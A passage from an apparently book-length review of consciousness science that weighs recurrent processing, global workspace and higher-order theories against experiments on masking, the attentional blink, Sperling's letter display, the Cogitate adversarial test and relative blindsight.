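If conscious perception involves an exchange between higher and lower brain areas, what people think they saw should interact with what they were shown, but only when they consciously saw it. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction between top-down decision-driven congruency effect...*, tested this prediction with colour words. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Conscious awareness changes how the brain processes conflicting information*, describes the two experiments.

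The first used continuous flash suppression, as Sklar's arithmetic experiment did, to hide a Chinese character that meant "yellow" or "blue". The 31 participants named the colour of a visible target, then chose which word had appeared. The target could conflict with the actual word, the word the person chose, or both. When people were bad at identifying the word, the two conflicts affected their reaction times independently. As the word became more visible, the effects began to interact, and the delay when both words conflicted with the target was smaller than the sum of the two separate delays.

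The second experiment was a reanalysis of data from 67 people who were shown "RED" or "BLUE" for 6 milliseconds before a mask. The effects interacted only on trials where people said they had seen something of the word. The words had the same physical strength on every trial, so a brighter or longer stimulus could not explain the difference.

The independence of the two effects is less informative than it seems. When the word was completely suppressed, it had no significant effect on reaction times, which left very little for the other effect to interact with. Suppose choosing a conflicting word goes with a delay of 30 milliseconds, and an unseen conflicting word causes a delay of 3. The combined delay will be 33 milliseconds if the effects are independent and 30 if they overlap completely, and a difference of 3 milliseconds is very hard to detect with 31 people.

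People also chose the word only after responding to the colour. A fast response may have made them think the word had matched. If so, the reaction time would be partly a cause of the supposed influence from above that is meant to explain it. The results fit recurrent processing theory, but the experiments measured only behaviour, so they do not show that any particular brain areas exchanged signals.

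### Feedback without a report

Evidence that people need feedback to see does not show that feedback always comes with experience. Lamme describes an experiment in which people watched a stream of black and white letters and looked for white vowels. Textured squares sometimes appeared around the letters. Afterwards, half the people said they had not seen any squares, but their brain recordings showed that the squares had triggered feedback between visual areas. When people did report the squares, the feedback was more widespread and possibly included frontal and parietal areas.

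Lamme argues that people may have experienced the squares and then forgotten them, because they were concentrating on the letters. That is possible, since the experimenters asked about the squares only afterwards. But we would expect the same recordings if people never experienced the squares and feedback in the visual cortex can be unconscious.

Forgetting is a less convincing explanation when an object is invisible even to someone looking for it. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) cites recordings of feedback in the visual cortex for objects that experimenters had suppressed from view. It also suggests that people can perceive the gist of a scene from the sweep alone, so feedback may not be necessary for experience. This is hard to establish, because feedback starts so soon after the first response that a glimpse could easily involve some.

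Researchers have also recorded local feedback in anaesthetised animals, which presumably experience nothing. Lamme and his colleagues have a partial answer. In 1998 they found that anaesthesia removes the extra V1 activity for figures but leaves the neurons' early responses largely intact, so perhaps only feedback that organises a scene into figures and background produces experience. Lamme would then have to specify in advance which feedback counts. He requires interactions "of sufficient strength", but unless researchers can set that threshold without asking people what they saw, a defender of the theory could dismiss every case of unconscious feedback as too weak.

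In *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, Melloni also doubts that combining information through feedback is enough to separate conscious from unconscious processing. In *A new low*, Kozuch acknowledges that contrary findings have made Lamme's theory less popular, but proposes to revise it rather than abandon it, partly because the rival theories that require higher-level processing now face contrary evidence too.

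### When a later event changes an earlier experience

Something that happens after a stimulus has gone can affect whether or how people see it. Psychologists call such effects postdictive, and masking is one of them. In another postdictive effect, a red spot flashes in one place and then a green spot flashes nearby. People often see a single spot that moves across and changes colour on the way, as if it turned green before the green spot flashed.

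In 2013, Claire Sergent and colleagues found a postdictive effect on whether people saw anything at all. They showed people a patch of stripes so faint that it was only just visible, then drew attention to where it had been. Even when this cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch, people judged the tilt of the stripes better and were more likely to say they had seen them.

Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel use postdictive effects to argue that conscious vision is too slow to guide rapid movements and is better suited to planning. If they are right, local feedback cannot be enough for experience. Feedback about the stripes should have started by about 160 milliseconds, but whether the person would see them was apparently still undecided at 400 milliseconds.

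A defender of Lamme can say that people experienced the stripes straight away but forgot them unless the cue came. Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne pointed out in 1992 that any postdictive effect has two possible explanations. The later event may have altered the experience before it took place, or it may have altered the person's memory of it afterwards. The cue could have improved judgements of the tilt either by helping to create an experience or by preserving a fading memory, so postdiction challenges Lamme's timetable but does not refute it.

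### Twelve letters at a glance

The best-known argument that people experience more than they can report uses an experiment by George Sperling. In 1960, he showed people twelve letters, in three rows of four, for about 50 milliseconds. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. Sperling then played a tone just after the letters disappeared, and its pitch indicated which row to name. People could now name about three of the four letters in that row. They did not know beforehand which row it would be, so they must have had information about three letters in every row, or nine altogether. When the tone came a second later, most of this advantage was gone.

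In 2007, Block used this result and later ones like it to argue that experience "overflows" access:

1. People say they saw all the letters, including those they could not name.
2. For a moment, their brains hold detailed information about most of the letters.
3. Working memory, which people use to report the letters, has room for only about four.
4. The best explanation is that people experience the detailed shapes of more letters than working memory can hold.

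People could have named any of the letters after the right tone, but this does not show that they had access to all of them at once. Any of twelve people can ride in a taxi with four seats, but they cannot all ride in it together. Block's argument requires only that people experience all or most of the letters together.

Critics reply that people are conscious of the display only in a general or partial way. They may experience twelve letters, or fragments of letters, without experiencing the exact shape of each. The details would be stored unconsciously until the tone made some of them conscious. In 2009, Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues tested how reliable people's impressions are by replacing some letters outside the chosen row with rotated or mirrored ones. People often still believed they had seen only real letters. Their general impression is therefore poor evidence that they experienced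 the details, though they could have experienced the odd shapes briefly and misidentified them.

*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* describes a stronger version of this reply, from Dehaene and colleagues. They think the impression of seeing everything in detail is an illusion. People can get the details of any part of a scene by attending to it, so they wrongly believe they were already experiencing all those details.

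In 2011, Phillips used postdiction to object to Block's argument. Block assumes that the tone selects from an experience that has already happened, but the tone might change the experience itself. On each trial, people might experience only one row in detail, with the tone determining which. Multiplying three letters by three rows would then be a mistake, because the three detailed rows would belong to different trials.

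This objection works best when the cue comes soon after the display. In a 2003 experiment by Rogier Landman and colleagues, people remembered the orientations of several rectangles, and a cue helped even when it came well over a second after the display disappeared. Known postdictive effects mostly last less than half a second, so a detailed but unconscious store explains Landman's result more easily. Lamme also describes a detailed store, whose contents vanish when a new scene appears or the eyes move, but he thinks people are conscious of what it holds. The experiments are strong evidence that the store exists but much weaker evidence that people experience everything in it.

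### Can anyone test for experience without access?

Block recognised that this disagreement is circular in much the same way as Schlicht describes for the search for neural correlates. Researchers study clear cases, where people report what they see. The processes that produce those reports are also active in these cases, so researchers have to decide whether to count those processes as part of consciousness.

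Block hoped to escape the circle by looking for the account that best fits the psychological and neural evidence together. Michael Cohen and Dennett replied in 2011 that no evidence could support experience without access. They imagined a surgeon who cuts all the connections between a person's colour areas and the rest of the brain but leaves those areas working normally. The person looks at a red apple and says that it has no colour. Feedback continues within the isolated areas, so a theory like Lamme's implies that the person experiences red. But the person would sincerely deny it, and nothing they did would suggest otherwise. Cohen and Dennett concluded that science cannot test a theory with this consequence.

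Phillips replies in *In defense of a distinction* that Block's argument needs a much weaker idea than experience that could never influence behaviour. The letters in Sperling's display could have influenced behaviour, because a tone at the right moment would have let the person name them. The thought experiment is therefore a better objection to Lamme's claim that local feedback is always sufficient for experience than to Block's argument from the letters.

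Lamme thinks the difficulty arises because researchers let reports overrule brain measurements, and he recommends giving both equal weight. He accepts that a scientific definition can override ordinary ideas, since people now accept that dolphins are mammals and sodium is a metal. His main argument is that activity in the frontal cortex cannot be what produces experience, because masked stimuli can activate it without being experienced. He concludes that feedback must be the essential ingredient.

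That conclusion does not follow. The masking experiments show that frontal activity without feedback is not enough, but both might be necessary. The comparison with dolphins also has a weakness, because biologists could check that dolphins breathe air and suckle their young without first deciding whether to call them mammals. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that when people report nothing, Lamme's only evidence of experience is the feedback itself.

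Lamme proposes one test that does not require a report. People see a surface as much the same colour in different lighting, even though the wavelengths of light reaching the eye change. If feedback produces experience and also causes learning, people who learn from unreported stimuli should learn about the colour rather than the wavelength. A critic could accept a positive result and still say that the brain had worked out the colour unconsciously.

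His example of split-brain patients has a similar limit. Surgery has separated the two halves of these patients' brains, and they often say they see nothing on the left, yet many can draw the object there with their left hand. This is a good reason not to treat speech as the only evidence of experience. But a drawing also counts as a report, so the example does not show experience without report.

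Those who believe that experience requires access also cannot test their view directly. People have to use attention and memory even to check their own experience, so they can never check whether it is missing without access. Phillips concludes that both sides can explain all the behaviour and disagree only about which parts of it involve consciousness.

### Two kinds of consciousness or two conditions?

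Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, try to resolve the dispute by proposing that phenomenal and access consciousness are two conditions every conscious state must meet, rather than two types of consciousness. The content must be in a form that could give it a particular feel, and other systems in the brain must have access to it in a way that influences thought or behaviour at least minimally. They count processing that fails either condition as unconscious.

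The present dispute has been compared to one about colour vision. One theory held that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, and another that the visual system codes colours as opposing pairs, such as red and green. Both were right, but about different stages of visual processing. In the same way, Lamme's theory might explain how the brain organises content that people can experience, and another theory might explain how the rest of the brain gains access to it.

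The proposal would change how researchers interpret Sperling's experiment. Experience could not exceed access, but it could exceed report, because memory and language limit what people can say about what they can access. If people can name only four letters but insist that they saw the whole display in rich detail, Mudrik and colleagues would try to explain both facts rather than use the first to dismiss the second.

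Phillips calls the plan a "partisan coup", because it uses a definition to give one side what it wanted. Block claims that people can have experiences without access. If "phenomenal" comes to mean only that a content could be experienced, theorists will need a new word for content that people actually experience without access, even if only to deny that such content exists. Phillips adds that philosophers already distinguish what makes an experience the particular experience it is from what makes it conscious at all, and that Block's distinction is different.

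Phillips is right that a definition cannot settle whether unreported letters are experienced. But the comparison with colour vision doesn't depend on the definition. Researchers could combine accounts of how the brain organises visual content and how people gain access to it, and still disagree about whether organising the content is already an experience.

### Unreportable is not the same as unconscious

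If Block and Lamme are right, a person might experience the shape of a letter even though it never reached the highest level, the stage from which reports come. Its absence from that level would explain why the person could not report the shape. The proposal's three claims could still be true, but they would not explain why some content is not experienced.

The hidden 9 and the unnamed letter would then need different explanations. The 9 started a sweep of activity that reached the motor cortex, but the mask interrupted the feedback, so the person did not experience the 9. Feedback about the letter continued in the visual cortex, so the person experienced it, but it did not enter working memory, which holds only a few items. Experimenters who count content as conscious only if people can report it when asked might class both as unconscious, and would risk mistaking the brain processes behind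 report for those behind experience.

If Block and Lamme are wrong, and people gain access to information when it reaches the highest level, then its failure to reach that level could explain why they neither report nor experience it. Feedback might still be necessary, because it could keep visual activity going long enough for other processes to use it.

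## Must content be shared across the brain to be reported?

Someone who sees a glass of water can drink it, pour it away or tell somebody about it. Dienes and Seth point out that a thirsty person with blindsight would do nothing of their own accord with a glass in the blind field, and could at most guess that it was there. Perhaps people can report information only when many brain processes can use it, and the highest level is the stage those processes share.

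### Processors, a workspace and ignition

The psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In this theory, the contents of a workspace reach all the brain's specialised processors. Baars compared the workspace to a theatre stage, where the processors compete for very limited room. As Rosenbloom and colleagues explain the comparison, a spotlight picks out the part of the stage's contents that becomes conscious.

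Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned this into a theory about neurons. Most processors have only local or medium-range connections, but workspace neurons have long fibres that link distant areas in both directions. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. If a signal excites enough workspace neurons, they excite the areas that sent it, and those areas excite them in turn. This feedback causes ignition, a sudden rise in activity that then sustains itself.

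A simple rule shows how such a loop can turn a small difference into an all-or-none one. Let x be the strength of a signal, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each exchange between lower and higher areas changes it to:

3x² − 2x³

This rule weakens any signal below 0.5 and strengthens any signal above it. After six exchanges, a signal that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.08, and one that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.92.

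Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, found this behaviour in a much more realistic simulation. Their network had four levels, with two competing representations at each. A very brief stimulus produced a pulse of activity that travelled up through the levels and died away. When the stimulus lasted longer than a critical time, a second, larger wave followed, in which the higher levels reactivated the lower ones for 200 to 300 milliseconds. When they cut the downward connections, only the first wave occurred.

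The team then presented the same near-threshold stimulus, lasting 15 milliseconds, 100 times. The second wave was usually either strong or missing. It was more likely if the first signals arrived when the neurons were already close to firing. The threshold also depended on a setting that represented alertness. A stimulus of 5 milliseconds could be enough at one setting, but at a lower one it had to last more than 30. At high alertness the network sometimes ignited by itself, and a stimulus that arrived during such an episode produced only the first wave. Dehaene and Changeux suggest that this is why people absorbed in thought can miss something obvious.

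The simulation makes a sharp threshold plausible, but it does not show that sharing information across the brain makes it reportable, because the network had no processes for speech, planning or long-term memory. Dehaene and Changeux assumed that in a fuller model the activity would spread to many other areas.

### Two ways to remain unreported

If report requires ignition, a stimulus can fail to cause it for more than one reason. Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, therefore divided the processing of stimuli into three classes:

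| Class | Signal | Attention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Too weak for ignition | On the stimulus or elsewhere | A digit with a mask almost immediately after it |
| Preconscious | Strong enough for ignition | Elsewhere | A clear word that appears while the person is busy with another |
| Conscious | Strong enough for ignition | On the stimulus | A digit that the person sees and can name |

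They took the word "preconscious" from Freud, who used it for unconscious processes that can easily become conscious. In their version, loops within the sensory areas hold a preconscious stimulus for a few hundred milliseconds. The person may still become conscious of the stimulus if the workspace becomes free during that time, but not if something else overwrites it first.

The proposal about levels explains unreported information in two ways. A masked digit affects behaviour without being reported because its signal is too weak to start the loop. An unattended word may produce strong activity in the visual cortex but go unreported because the workspace is occupied. Paying more attention to them should make the word reportable, but not the digit.

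Attention can still change the effect of a hidden digit. Naccache's team found that the effect disappeared when people could not direct their attention to the right moment. Wilfried Kunde and colleagues studied trials on which the prime and target called for different responses. People became more careful on the next trial if they had seen the conflict, but not if it was hidden. Once they had become more careful, however, the effect of hidden primes changed too. A hidden prime could therefore influence a response without leading people to change their strategy, as one would expect if fewer processes could use it.

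Dehaene and colleagues also list three reasons why some information can never be reported. It may exist only in the strengths of connections between neurons, as a learned rule might. It may be spread over so many neurons that no small group represents it. For example, the activity of V1 as a whole contains enough information to show that a face is present, but people do not see the face unless later areas extract it. Finally, the neurons that carry the information may have no two-way link with the workspace, as may be true of those that control breathing. Only in this last case does the brain have a representation that other processes could use and fail to pass it on.

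The classification can also make workspace theory too easy to defend. When experimenters drew attention away from masked and unmasked shapes, visibility was associated with differences only in the visual cortex. Dehaene and colleagues reply that the unmasked shapes were probably preconscious, so the experiment had no conscious condition. They may be right, but confirming this requires asking people on each trial what they saw. Otherwise, anyone could call a stimulus preconscious whenever it failed to activate the workspace.

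### A threshold near 44 milliseconds

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, looked for ignition in 12 people. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, and then a mask of four letters surrounded its location. The delay from the start of the digit to the start of the mask varied from 16 to 100 milliseconds. On each trial, people said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility".

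Most ratings were near one end of the scale or the other. The share of digits that people rated as seen rose steeply as the delay increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds, with an average midpoint of 43.9 milliseconds. Accuracy in comparing the digit with 5 rose similarly, with a midpoint of 40.8 milliseconds.

The team also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and subtracted the response to the mask. The earliest responses to the digit hardly changed with the delay. Later responses in visual areas grew as the delay increased, but without the steep rise seen in the ratings. Only a wave called the P3 rose that steeply. It began about 270 milliseconds after the digit and seemed to come from frontal, parietal and temporal areas together. At a delay of 50 milliseconds, when people saw the digit on only some trials, only the P3 differed between trials where they saw it and trials where they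 did not.

These results fit ignition well. They also suggest that a build-up of activity in the visual cortex is not enough for report. Lamme could accept this, because he thinks people can experience what they cannot report. The location of the P3 is less certain, since the team had to infer it from scalp recordings, and some of the statistical effects were weak. The timing may also vary with the experiment. In *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report*, brain responses to seen and unseen targets did not differ until about 360 milliseconds.

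At the 50-millisecond delay, digits that people rated as unseen still produced a small P3, and people compared them with 5 more accurately than chance. Every unseen digit may have reached the late network and produced a weak response that soon faded. Alternatively, a few digits may have caused full ignition but still received low ratings. The average would look the same in both cases. If the first explanation is right, report depends on whether the network amplifies the information, because even unseen information reaches it.

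### Missing the second of two words

Researchers use the attentional blink to study what happens when a strong signal fails to reach the workspace, because masking weakens the signal. People look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, and they often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. *Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, a review of brain rhythms during the blink, reports that they miss it most often when the gap is about 300 milliseconds. If the gap is longer, they usually see both.

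In 2005, Claire Sergent and colleagues compared gaps of 258 and 688 milliseconds. At the shorter gap, people often gave the second word the same visibility rating as a blank. Yet for about the first 180 milliseconds, their brains responded strongly to these words, and almost exactly as they did to words people saw. The responses then began to differ, and from about 270 milliseconds only seen words produced widespread activity in frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

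Workspace theory explains the blink by competition. While the first word occupies the workspace, its neurons inhibit those that would represent the second. The simulated network showed the same inhibition. The blink is better evidence for the theory than masking in one respect. The visual cortex at first responded equally strongly to the second word whether or not people saw it, so a weaker signal from the eyes doesn't explain why they failed to report it.

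If a missed stimulus is preconscious, a later event might still bring it into the workspace. In *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, a tone played after a fairly visible target changed how often people reported seeing the target. But the experiment could not show whether the tone acted on an unconscious trace or on an experience that people would otherwise have been unable to report.

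### When nobody has to report

In all these experiments, people had to remember the stimulus, judge it and prepare an answer, so the late activity might reflect this work. To find out, experimenters have measured brain activity when people see something but have no reason to report it.

In 2012, Michael Pitts and colleagues recorded brain activity while people did a task with squares appearing in the background. People noticed the squares once they knew about them, but the squares produced a P3 only when people had to look for them. Two years later, Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed a different picture to each eye, which makes people see the two in alternation. The team used eye movements and pupil size to work out which picture people were seeing. Frontal activity accompanied each change when people reported it, but much of that activity was absent when they did not have to report.

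Michel and Morales call the resulting objection to prefrontal theories the "argument from report" and defend the theories against it. One possible defence is that a P3 on the scalp and a rise in average activity are only two signs of what the frontal lobes do, and both could disappear while a smaller group of neurons still carried the content. On the other hand, people can still think about what they see when they don't have to press a button, and Block warns that this thinking may be the only reason researchers can decode what they see from the prefrontal cortex.

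The missing P3 is a problem even for an account of report alone, not experience. People who noticed the squares could have reported them at any moment, but the P3 appears only when the squares matter to the task. It is therefore a sign that people are using the information, while workspace theory requires a sign that the information is available for use.

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for a sign of this kind in how much brain responses vary. Suppose ignition adds 4 units of activity on half the trials and nothing on the rest. The average is 2, and the variance, which measures how far trials spread around the average, is:

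4² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4

If every trial instead added exactly 2 units, the average would be the same but the variance would be 0. With all-or-none responses, variance should therefore peak when the stimulus is at threshold, and fall when nearly all or nearly no stimuli cause ignition.

Sergent's team played sounds of different intensities and found that, for activity later than about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a sound, a model with two separate outcomes fitted single trials better than models without them. The model could predict whether people would report a sound. When they did not have to report sounds but were occasionally asked what was on their minds, it could also help predict their answers. This is good evidence that some all-or-none activity does not depend on a task, but weaker evidence for a workspace, because activity can be all-or-none without every processor receiving its content.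 Block favours an alternative called the "global playground", in which content can circulate between brain areas without being committed to a task.

### The Cogitate test

Researchers' choice of methods can also favour a theory before they have any results. Mudrik et al. (2025) cite an analysis in which an experiment's methods predicted which theory it would support, regardless of the results. The Cogitate Consortium tried to prevent this with an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand which results would count against each theory, and neutral researchers run the experiment.

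*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome of a test between these two theories. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts could do. It locates that network mainly at the back of the cortex and doesn't require content to be broadcast across the brain.

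The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They looked for two targets in each block, so half the pictures belonged to categories irrelevant to the task. The consortium used brain scans on 120 people, magnetic recordings on 102, and electrodes inside the brains of 34 people with epilepsy.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
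|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | In the prefrontal cortex as well as elsewhere | Mostly at the back | Category in both, but orientation clearly only at the back |
| What happens while it stays in view? | Brief prefrontal activity when it appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back throughout | Prefrontal activity only when it appeared, and some lasting activity at the back |
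| Which areas become synchronised? | Prefrontal and category-specific areas, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | No lasting synchrony at the back, and brief prefrontal links on an additional measure |

The electrode recordings distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex, even when the pictures were irrelevant to the task. The prefrontal information was stronger and lasted longer when the pictures were relevant, so the task accounted for only part of it. Adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back did not improve accuracy. This fits both theories, because an area that only passes on information cannot add any.

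Workspace theory failed most clearly when the pictures disappeared. People surely noticed the screen go blank, so the workspace should have ignited again. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, 99 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. The analysis did find such pairs in visual areas. The result for integrated information theory is harder to interpret because the theory predicted lasting synchrony involving the earliest visual areas, and only 12 electrodes were there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

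In their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, workspace theorists stress that visible pictures produced ignition when they appeared, whether or not they mattered to the task. They also object that every picture was easy to see, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claim about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. The second point is good, because a test with only visible pictures can show that a supposed ingredient of consciousness is missing, but not that it is present only when people are conscious of something. The first point is weaker, because the reply counts activity between 200 and 800 milliseconds, whereas the agreed prediction was for 300 to 500.

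Neither point explains the missing response at the end. Its absence also matters because, when a picture stays in view, the theory says the workspace holds it silently between the two bursts while the experience continues. But in the 2006 classification, information stored silently in connections is inaccessible until neurons become active again. Workspace theorists need to explain why a silent trace accompanies experience in the first case but not the second.

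*Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and that the more important lesson is about what researchers can measure. More tests are coming. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* mentions that the consortium designed two experiments. The consortium's other experiment, in which people playing a video game sometimes fail to notice pictures, should address the objection about visible stimuli more directly. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, and to interfere with the prefrontal cortex as well as record from it. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* sets out a separate project that compares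 integrated information theory with rivals other than the workspace theory.

### A top level or a hub?

Dehaene and Changeux place workspace neurons "on top of" the automatic processors, which makes the workspace sound like the highest level. When they cut the downward connections in their simulation, signals could still reach the top, but the network did not ignite. Ignition therefore required the top to influence the levels below it as well as receive signals from them.

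Rosenbloom and colleagues compare the workspace to the working memory in a general model of the mind, a hub through which other modules exchange information. Such a hub need not be at a high level of the system. In the brain, the workspace is spread over several lobes, and ignition reactivates visual areas that first responded much earlier. The tilt of a face could remain coded in the visual cortex while workspace neurons made it available for speech, memory and planning.

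On this reading, the proposal's second claim changes from "the highest level does not represent the hidden number" to "too few processes can use the hidden number". The hierarchy still helps explain why early areas have information before other processes do, and why a weak signal fades as it travels through the brain. But the failure to share the information explains why people cannot report it. This explanation also avoids the difficulty with abstraction, because a hub can pass on a particular angle as easily as a general category.

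It is hard to say how many processes information must reach to count as shared. A hidden 9 affects visual areas, areas that code quantity and the motor cortex, and some experiments suggest that unreported content also reaches the prefrontal cortex. If researchers count information as shared only when speech or another means of report can use it, the explanation becomes circular again.

### Finding ignition without asking

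The risk of circularity is real, because the field usually identifies consciousness by report. *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* describes subjective reports as a "defining criterion" for research. That is a reasonable way to start, provided that researchers can then recognise ignition by other signs. Several have been proposed:

- At a fixed stimulus strength near the threshold, activity is strong on some trials and nearly absent on others.
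- Activity outlasts a brief stimulus. Dehaene (2026) gives a minimum of about 100 to 200 milliseconds.
- Activity in the relevant sensory areas rises again after the first response.
- Distant areas become synchronised. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) list this among the signs of conscious access, along with late sensory amplification and activity across prefrontal and parietal areas.

In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients who read briefly flashed words. Masked words activated many areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but did not synchronise activity between distant areas. When the words were unmasked, four different markers of conscious access appeared together. Since the masks also weakened the signal, the comparison cannot show that the markers depend on reportability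 alone.

A local circuit could also produce lasting all-or-none activity, so only signs of long-distance communication between brain areas are specific to a workspace. Even these don't show what the receiving areas do with the information. Researchers would need to choose the signs in advance and test uses other than report. People should also be able to avoid naming the stimulus, remember it, or follow a new instruction about it when the signs appear, and should lose these abilities together when the signs are absent.

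Sharing would not be enough for report if people sincerely denied seeing anything while all the signs of sharing were present, and it would not be necessary if they could accurately describe something without those signs. The Cogitate study does not establish that sharing is unnecessary, even though the orientation of its faces was plain to see and hardly detectable in the prefrontal cortex. Nobody asked participants to report the orientation at the time, and the prefrontal cortex is only one part of the workspace.

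## Must a system represent its own states to report them?

Higher-order theories of consciousness take the highest level of a system to be the stage that represents the system's own states. On these theories, a perception that this stage does not represent is unconscious, even if it is strong, occurs late in processing and guides many other processes. Information about a 9 could reach speech, memory and planning all at once, and the person might still be unable to say "I see a 9" if nothing in their brain represented them as seeing it.

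### A thought about a perception

In the best-known version, by the philosopher David Rosenthal, a state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that they are in it. To see a 9 consciously, the person needs the thought "I am seeing a 9", which is the last step in Dienes and Perner's ordering. The thought must also seem to come directly. Someone with blindsight may conclude "I must be seeing a disc" after an experimenter tells them their guesses are correct, but this conclusion does not make them experience the disc.

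In Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about it. That thought can itself be unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end. It becomes conscious only when a third state represents it, as happens when people deliberately reflect on their experience. So in this theory, people usually report what their highest state is about without being aware of that state.

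It is less obvious why someone would need a thought about their own perception to say "there is a 9", which is only about the world. Rosenthal distinguishes expressing a perception from reporting that one has it, and his theory mainly explains reporting. But the proposal about levels has to explain both, because people who miss a hidden 9 neither say "there is a 9" nor report seeing one.

### Judging whether a signal reflects the world

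Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory fills this gap. Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* that the brain needs a mechanism to judge whether a signal reflects the world at that moment, because random noise, memories and expectations can also make neurons fire. This mechanism, which Michel calls the discriminator, probably combines several cues, including how far the signal stands out from the usual noise and whether it changes with the person's intentions.

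The discriminator's output refers to the perception without copying it, like a pointer in a computer, which gives the address where information is stored. If the signal for a red dot is at address 101, the output means roughly "101 reflects the world as it is right now". The processes that form beliefs can then look up the address and produce the belief that there is a red dot. If the discriminator never picks up the signal, the person is not aware of seeing the dot and has no inclination to believe it is there, so they would not mention it. The signal might still affect their behaviour by another route.

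Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, treats reports of awareness as decisions about the brain's own model of what it perceives. The states behind these decisions are simple, ranging from "absent" to "present", whatever the person is looking at. Suppose the brain expects nothing on 80 per cent of trials, an apple on 10 per cent and an orange on 10 per cent. It then receives a faint signal that is twice as likely if there is an apple as it is otherwise:

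P(nothing) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.73

The person should say that nothing is there. But if an experimenter insists that there was a fruit, the person should choose the apple, which is now twice as likely as the orange. This resembles blindsight, although the example needs only one signal and one set of expectations.

In Fleming's model, when a person sees a 9, the highest level represents only that something is present, and lower levels represent that it is a 9. When the person misses the 9, the highest level does not represent that something is present.

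### Equal accuracy, unequal awareness

If awareness depends on a further judgement, an experiment should be able to change how often people report seeing something without changing how well they identify it. Lau and Passingham (2006) tested this in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, using masked squares and diamonds. People named the shape and then said whether they had seen it or guessed. Accuracy was about the same at two gaps between shape and mask, but at the shorter gap people more often said they had guessed.

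In brain scans, part of the prefrontal cortex towards the side of the head was more active at the longer gap. *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006), which reproduces parts of the paper, reports that no other area differed in this comparison. Activity in the parietal lobe was related to accuracy but did not differ significantly between the gaps. These results support a separate stage for awareness, but the difference in behaviour was small. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, put the difference in the number of "seen" trials at about 10 per cent.

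A calculation shows how a judging stage could produce such a result. Suppose diamonds produce signals that average 1 and squares signals that average −1, with a standard deviation of 1. People who answer according to the sign will be right 84 per cent of the time. Doubling the averages and the standard deviation in a second condition leaves accuracy unchanged. But if the judging stage accepts any signal more than 2 from zero, it will accept 16 per cent of signals in the first condition and 52 per cent in the second. It treats the second set as more reliable because it does not allow for the extra noise. If its cutoff doubled along with the noise, it would accept 16 per cent in both.

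The same percentages would result if people had equally clear experiences in both conditions but used a fixed rule for saying "seen".

A more specific criticism is that people used different cues at the two gaps. When the shape and mask fused at the shorter gap, the background showed through as four small black triangles, which revealed the shape. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, first reproduced the original result with 30 students. They then asked 22 others which of two columns had a missing dot, a task in which fusion provided no extra cue. They found two pairs of gaps with equal accuracy, and people reported awareness equally often within each pair. For another 11 people, they changed the instructions from "actually saw" to "think that you saw". These people answered "seen" far more often, with no change in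 accuracy.

Balsdon and Azzopardi (2015), in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, also made the effect disappear, either by measuring accuracy with a task less open to bias or by changing the criterion for counting a shape as seen. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, reply that an extreme criterion can hide a real difference. If only people over 600 pounds counted as overweight, Americans and residents of Hong Kong would seem equally heavy. They add that later experiments reproduced the effect with better-matched cues and a measure of accuracy that allowed for bias. But they say Lau's laboratory stopped using this method, mainly because the effect was small.

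The reply supports the difference in reports better than the higher-order explanation, because the gap may have changed only what people were willing to call "seen".

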